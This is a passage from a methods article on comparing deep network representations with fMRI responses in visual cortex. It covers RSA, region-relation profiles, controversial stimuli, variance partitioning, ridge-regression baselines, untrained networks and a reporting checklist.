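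But all these tests include the right answer among the candidates, whereas in a real comparison none of the candidates is the brain. Even if RSA could rank the candidates perfectly, the top-ranked network might still use different features from the brain, because it only has to match the brain better than the other networks tested.

### Relations between regions

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 networks, including much newer ones, and added a stricter criterion. Their fMRI data covered 19 visual regions in 10 people who watched three-second videos. For each region, they used 1,000 videos to choose each network's best layer, then scored that layer on 102 others, which each person had watched ten times.

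V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained on video without labels, had the best scores overall, but very different networks came close, including CLIP and a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. In V1, the best V-JEPA 2 network scored 0.57, where 1 equals the average match between two people, and MViT, which learned to recognise actions from labelled videos, scored 0.56. Höfling and colleagues counted a network as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95% interval, and most regions had several such networks.

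An additional criterion uses a region's relations to other regions. Matching V1 in one person with each of the 19 regions in another person gives V1 a profile of 19 scores, and the same procedure gives a profile for every other region. The profiles were consistent across people and differed between regions. For six regions, including V1, they also resembled the anatomical connections measured in 1,065 other people more than chance would predict. A network layer's scores with the same 19 regions also form a profile. If the layer is a good model of V1, its profile should correlate highly with V1's.

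No network matched the level of agreement between people. The V-JEPA 2 networks did poorly for most regions, despite their high scores. Requiring a network to be among the best on both criteria left far fewer candidates for most regions.

This makes accidental matches less likely, because a network that matches V1 using other features would also have to reproduce V1's relations to 18 other regions. They are still possible because all 19 scores come from the same videos, and two features that vary together across those videos may produce similar profiles.

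Cao and Yamins give a more general reason to expect shared features, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so systems that do hard tasks well should end up alike. Höfling and colleagues agree that constraints narrow the options, but point out that better performance has recently stopped bringing networks closer to the brain. They suggest that moderate matches may reflect general visual statistics that both brains and networks have adapted to, and that many different computations could build on those statistics.

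The weaker a match to the brain is, the more kinds of features could produce it. The V1 matches in THINGS-720 are weak. By the rough estimate given earlier, a perfect copy of the structure shared by the three participants would score about 0.19. The untrained network scored 0.053, which is 28% of that, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the shared structure. A great many different features could score as high.

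## Further checks and what to report

The pixel control is limited to the images a study used. If pixel similarity and category are confounded in those images, no regression can separate their effects. Other checks change the images, the comparison networks or the method of linking networks to voxels, and some can detect errors that the pixel control misses.

### Images that separate shape from category

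A researcher who hasn't yet chosen the images can pick ones in which the competing properties are unrelated. Bracci and Op de Beeck built a set like this to separate shape from category. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* describes the set, which has 54 greyscale pictures from six categories, including animals, minerals and tools. Each category contains nine objects of different shapes, matched to objects of the same shapes in the other categories.

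Crossing two properties like this doesn't make their matrices exactly uncorrelated, because no two pictures share both shape and category. If each matrix records only "same" or "different", and the set has one picture for each combination, the correlation is −1/√n for n pictures. That is −0.5 for four pictures, as in the rearranged dog, sheep, hammer and saw, but only −0.14 for 54. In practice, similarity is a matter of degree, and when 16 people arranged the 54 pictures by shape and by category, the two matrices correlated at 0.006.

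In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used these pictures to compare four networks with the fMRI responses of 14 people. They first tested whether simple features could predict category by training a classifier on GIST descriptors of some shapes and testing it on others. It identified the category 10% of the time, below the chance level of 17%, but a similar classifier identified the shape 69% of the time.

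V1's matrix correlated at about 0.18 with the shape matrix and 0.01 with the category matrix. In anterior ventral temporal cortex, a high-level region that overlaps with IT, the correlations were 0.04 for shape and 0.06 for category, which did not differ significantly. All four networks matched this region best in their final layer.

Controlling for shape hardly changed that match, because the design had already removed most of shape's influence. Shape correlated at roughly 0.3 with the final layers but only 0.04 with the brain region, and the partial correlation formula subtracts the product of the two, only about 0.012.

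A balanced design can still leave shape and category correlated. Zeman and colleagues also used 32 pictures that crossed animals and other objects with elongated and rounded shapes. Four people's ratings of shape and category correlated at 0.48 in this set, perhaps because animals share details such as heads and legs. Zeman and colleagues therefore had to use partial correlations.

Separating two properties also leaves all others uncontrolled. V1's match with the networks' convolutional layers stayed fairly high after either shape or category was removed, so V1 and these layers must have something else in common.

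The same approach works for pixel similarity. Before scanning anyone, the researcher can compute the pixel and category matrices for a large pool of photographs and swap photographs until the correlation between the two matrices is close to zero. This takes little effort, but the final set may be less typical of natural scenes.

### Images on which the networks disagree

Images can also be chosen to separate rival networks. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, developed a method that treats each network in turn as if it were the brain. It checks how well a second copy of that network, trained from different starting weights, predicts the first copy's dissimilarities, and how well the rival networks predict them. If d is the second copy's score minus the best rival's score, the method adjusts the images to maximise the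 average of

−exp(−10d)

over all the networks. A lead of 0.1 contributes −0.37, but a deficit of 0.1 contributes −2.72, so the search concentrates on networks that a rival would beat.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, applied the method to six copies of VGG-16 trained on different tasks or image sets. They tested the networks against behaviour instead of fMRI. In three experiments, 864 participants ranked six pairs of faces per trial by how different the two faces in each pair looked.

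With randomly generated faces shown from the front, no two networks differed significantly. With optimised faces, two networks trained on synthetic faces, one to identify people and one to reconstruct pictures, did worse than the other four.

The second experiment showed the two faces in each pair from different viewpoints, which made pixel similarity a poor guide to identity. One network had learned to infer the three-dimensional shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a synthetic face. It outperformed the network that reconstructed synthetic faces by 0.07 with random faces and 0.31 with optimised ones, measured in Fisher-transformed correlations.

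The ranking still depended on the type of image. Golan and colleagues had cautioned that the three-dimensional network had an advantage, because the same software generated its training images and the test faces. With photorealistic faces from other software, a network trained to identify people in real photographs beat all five others, although it had been one of the weakest with random faces shown from different viewpoints.

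Golan and colleagues treat scores on optimised images as a way to compare networks, not as a measure of how good a network is in general. Their search requires networks and image software that gradients can pass through, and it distinguishes only between the networks included in it.

A researcher with existing fMRI data can instead select some of the images that participants have already seen. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* describes a method for finding stimuli on which networks agree to different degrees. The selection should use only the networks' matrices, because choosing images by their brain responses would bias the comparison.

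### Splitting the explained variance

If the images can't be changed, the variance partitioning described earlier can still measure the overlap. It takes three regressions of the brain region's ranks: one on the network's ranks (x), one on the covariate's (z), and one on both. If R² is the share of variance that a regression explains, then

unique to the network = R²(x, z) − R²(z)

unique to the covariate = R²(x, z) − R²(x)

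shared = R²(x) + R²(z) − R²(x, z).

The scores reported earlier give approximate values for the untrained network and brightness in V1. Their match scores are 0.053 and 0.054, and their matrices correlate at about 0.6.

| Predictors of V1's ranks | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.28% |
| Brightness | 0.29% |
| Both | 0.36% |

The unique parts are therefore 0.07% for the network and 0.08% for brightness, and the shared part is 0.21%. Brightness can account for about three quarters of what the network explains.

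The regressions can't assign the shared part to either predictor, because the split depends on which one is entered first. If the network is entered first, it explains 0.28% and brightness adds 0.08%. If brightness is entered first, it explains 0.29% and the network adds 0.07%. The total is the same in both orders, so the data give no reason to prefer one.

The shared part can be negative. In the earlier hypothetical case where the network closely resembled the pixel matrix, it is −0.36%. A negative value makes no sense as an amount of overlap, but it is a useful sign of suppression.

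The unique parts also depend on which other predictors are in the regression. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* (Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 networks with the fMRI responses of 16 people to indoor scenes. The networks had the same architecture and training images but were trained on different tasks. For each of 15 brain regions, the study partitioned the variance among the three networks that best matched that region's responses.

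In V1, a network trained to detect edges had the largest unique part. In PHC2, a region further forward, two networks trained on semantic tasks had smaller unique parts than one trained on a three-dimensional task. A network's unique part shrinks when another network in the analysis resembles it, and falls to zero if the other is an exact duplicate. Because the two semantic networks resemble each other, Dwivedi and colleagues decline to conclude that the three-dimensional network was better.

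Adding predictors can only raise R² on the data used for fitting or leave it unchanged. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore used held-out data to measure how much their three networks explained together. They fitted the regression on half the images, using the average matrix of all but one participant, and tested it on the other half in the remaining participant.

### Brightness and contrast under a fitted readout

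The strongest simple baseline for V1 in Leutenegger's November study came from a fitted readout, or mapping from features to voxels, instead of RSA. Ridge regression, a common way of fitting it, chooses an intercept b and weights w for each voxel to minimise

Σ(yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)² + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the voxel's response to image i and xᵢ is the list of features for that image. The penalty α keeps the weights small. Without it, hundreds of features could fit the noise in a few hundred responses.

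Leutenegger divided the images into eight groups, fitted the weights on seven and predicted responses to the eighth, repeating this until every image had a prediction. Further splits within the seven groups determined α. Each voxel's score was the correlation between its predicted and measured responses over all the images, and each network's score was the median of these correlations over reliable voxels.

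This procedure is insensitive to a response profile across voxels that is the same for every image. Such a profile adds a different constant to each voxel's responses, which changes the voxel's intercept but not its weights or the correlation. RSA with correlation distance compares patterns across voxels, so these constants don't cancel.

The next table shows the V1 scores reported earlier along with the untrained network's THINGS-720 score. All scores use features averaged over a 4 × 4 grid.

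| Features | THINGS-720 | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and local contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Network trained by backpropagation | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |

The baseline's lead over the trained network is small, and Leutenegger gives no interval for it, but the baseline scored higher in all three THINGS participants and all eight NSD participants. Even with only one brightness value and one contrast value per photograph, it scored 0.081 in THINGS-720, compared with 0.064 for the trained network's 32 filter averages.

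This doesn't mean that ridge regression always favours small sets of features. In an object-responsive region in NSD, the baseline scored below both networks.

The chance level for these scores is below zero. When the features carry no information, the predictions stay close to the average response to the training images. If the left-out images happen to evoke strong responses, the training images have a lower average, so predictions and responses are negatively correlated. Shuffling the features across images gave scores of about −0.075 in THINGS-720.

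It is still unclear how much the trained network improves the score beyond brightness and contrast alone. Combining the two sets of features under a single penalty had lowered the score, so Leutenegger tried a separate penalty for each set. This should score at least about as well as the brightness and contrast baseline, because a very large penalty on the network's features effectively removes them. But some fits scored up to 0.007 below the baseline, and Leutenegger did not interpret the results.

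### Why ridge and RSA can rank networks differently

The trained network scored higher than the untrained one under ridge regression in both data sets, but the untrained network scored higher in V1 under RSA in the April study. The regression result alone doesn't refute the RSA ranking.

Suppose a brain region responds only to contrast. Network A has one unit that measures contrast exactly and another that measures colour over a range ten times as large. Network B has a single unit that measures contrast with some error. Colour dominates the distances between A's responses, so B can score higher under RSA. Ridge regression can give A's colour unit a weight of almost zero, so A scores higher under ridge regression. Both results are correct, because B's distances are closer to the region's but A contains the better information about contrast.

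The stronger evidence against the April ranking comes from RSA, where the untrained network's lead nearly disappeared after within-session normalisation. Ridge regression ignores average voxel responses even when they are meaningful, and Avitan and Golan's simulations suggest that flexible fitting can make it harder to identify the right model.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network's score shows how much of a match comes from the architecture and the images alone. If training is the only difference between two networks, the difference in their scores measures its effect on the match. Even if the scores are equal, training may have changed which features match the region.

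One random set of weights isn't enough, because a single untrained network could be unusual. In NSD, the correlation between a network's matrix and its own amplitude matrix ranged from 0.40 to 0.71 across five untrained networks, but only from 0.18 to 0.24 across the five trained networks.

Batch normalisation, which many networks use, can also confound comparisons between trained and untrained networks. It subtracts a stored mean from each filter's output and divides by a stored standard deviation. Training updates these values, but in an untrained network they usually remain at 0 and 1, which leaves the output almost unchanged. The trained and untrained networks then differ in their normalisation as well as their weights.

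To separate the two, Leutenegger updated the stored values in untrained networks by passing images through them, without changing any weights. When these images were the same size as the test images, the untrained network kept almost all of its lead in V1. But in the November study, values from 32-pixel images produced the previously mentioned difference of 0.047 between two untrained networks. Under ridge regression, the same two networks differed by only 0.002. A paper should therefore report which images set these values and what size they were.

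Another way to test an explanation is to change only the stored values. As image size increased, one version of the untrained network became less similar to the brightness matrix but matched V1 better, so similarity to brightness alone can't explain the resolution effect.

### A second data set

A good replication applies the same analysis to other people and images, with the main choices fixed in advance. For example, the plan for Leutenegger's ridge analysis predated the main analysis of THINGS-720, but Leutenegger already knew some of the results. Applying the plan unchanged to NSD was a cleaner test. There, the untrained network scored below the trained one in all eight participants, whether the features were averaged over the whole image, a 4 × 4 grid or an 8 × 8 grid.

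Neither the April RSA result nor the effect of image size replicated under NSD's standard normalisation. The untrained network trailed the trained one by 0.017 to 0.023 at every image size from 32 to 224 pixels. For six larger networks, the trained version was ahead of the untrained one in V1, whether or not units were standardised. For four of these networks, the ranking in THINGS-720 had depended on the analysis.

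A failed replication doesn't identify the cause, and Leutenegger needed further analyses to trace the discrepancy to normalisation.

A successful replication can repeat an error. With raw voxel responses, the lead from the common response profile appeared in all 11 participants across the two data sets.

### A reporting list

Most of the items below require no new scans, and each can reveal a specific error.

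| What to report | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Correlations of the pixel matrix with the category, brain and network matrices | The control could hardly lower the score, or it removed category along with pixel similarity |
| Scores before and after each control, and after all controls together | The conclusion depends on which covariate the researcher chose |
| Results with other distances and normalisations, for both voxels and units | The ranking comes from one analysis choice |
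| Which image pairs were left out, and why | Noise from the same scanner run looks like agreement between people |
| Intervals from resampling images, and each participant's score | The interval is too narrow, or one person accounts for the result |
| The lower noise bound | A low score reflects noisy data instead of a poor model |
| A baseline of brightness and local contrast | The network gets credit for what simple image properties can do |
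| Several untrained networks, with their normalisation settings | Training gets credit for an effect of architecture or normalisation |
| The same analysis on a second data set | The result is specific to one set of images, people or scans |
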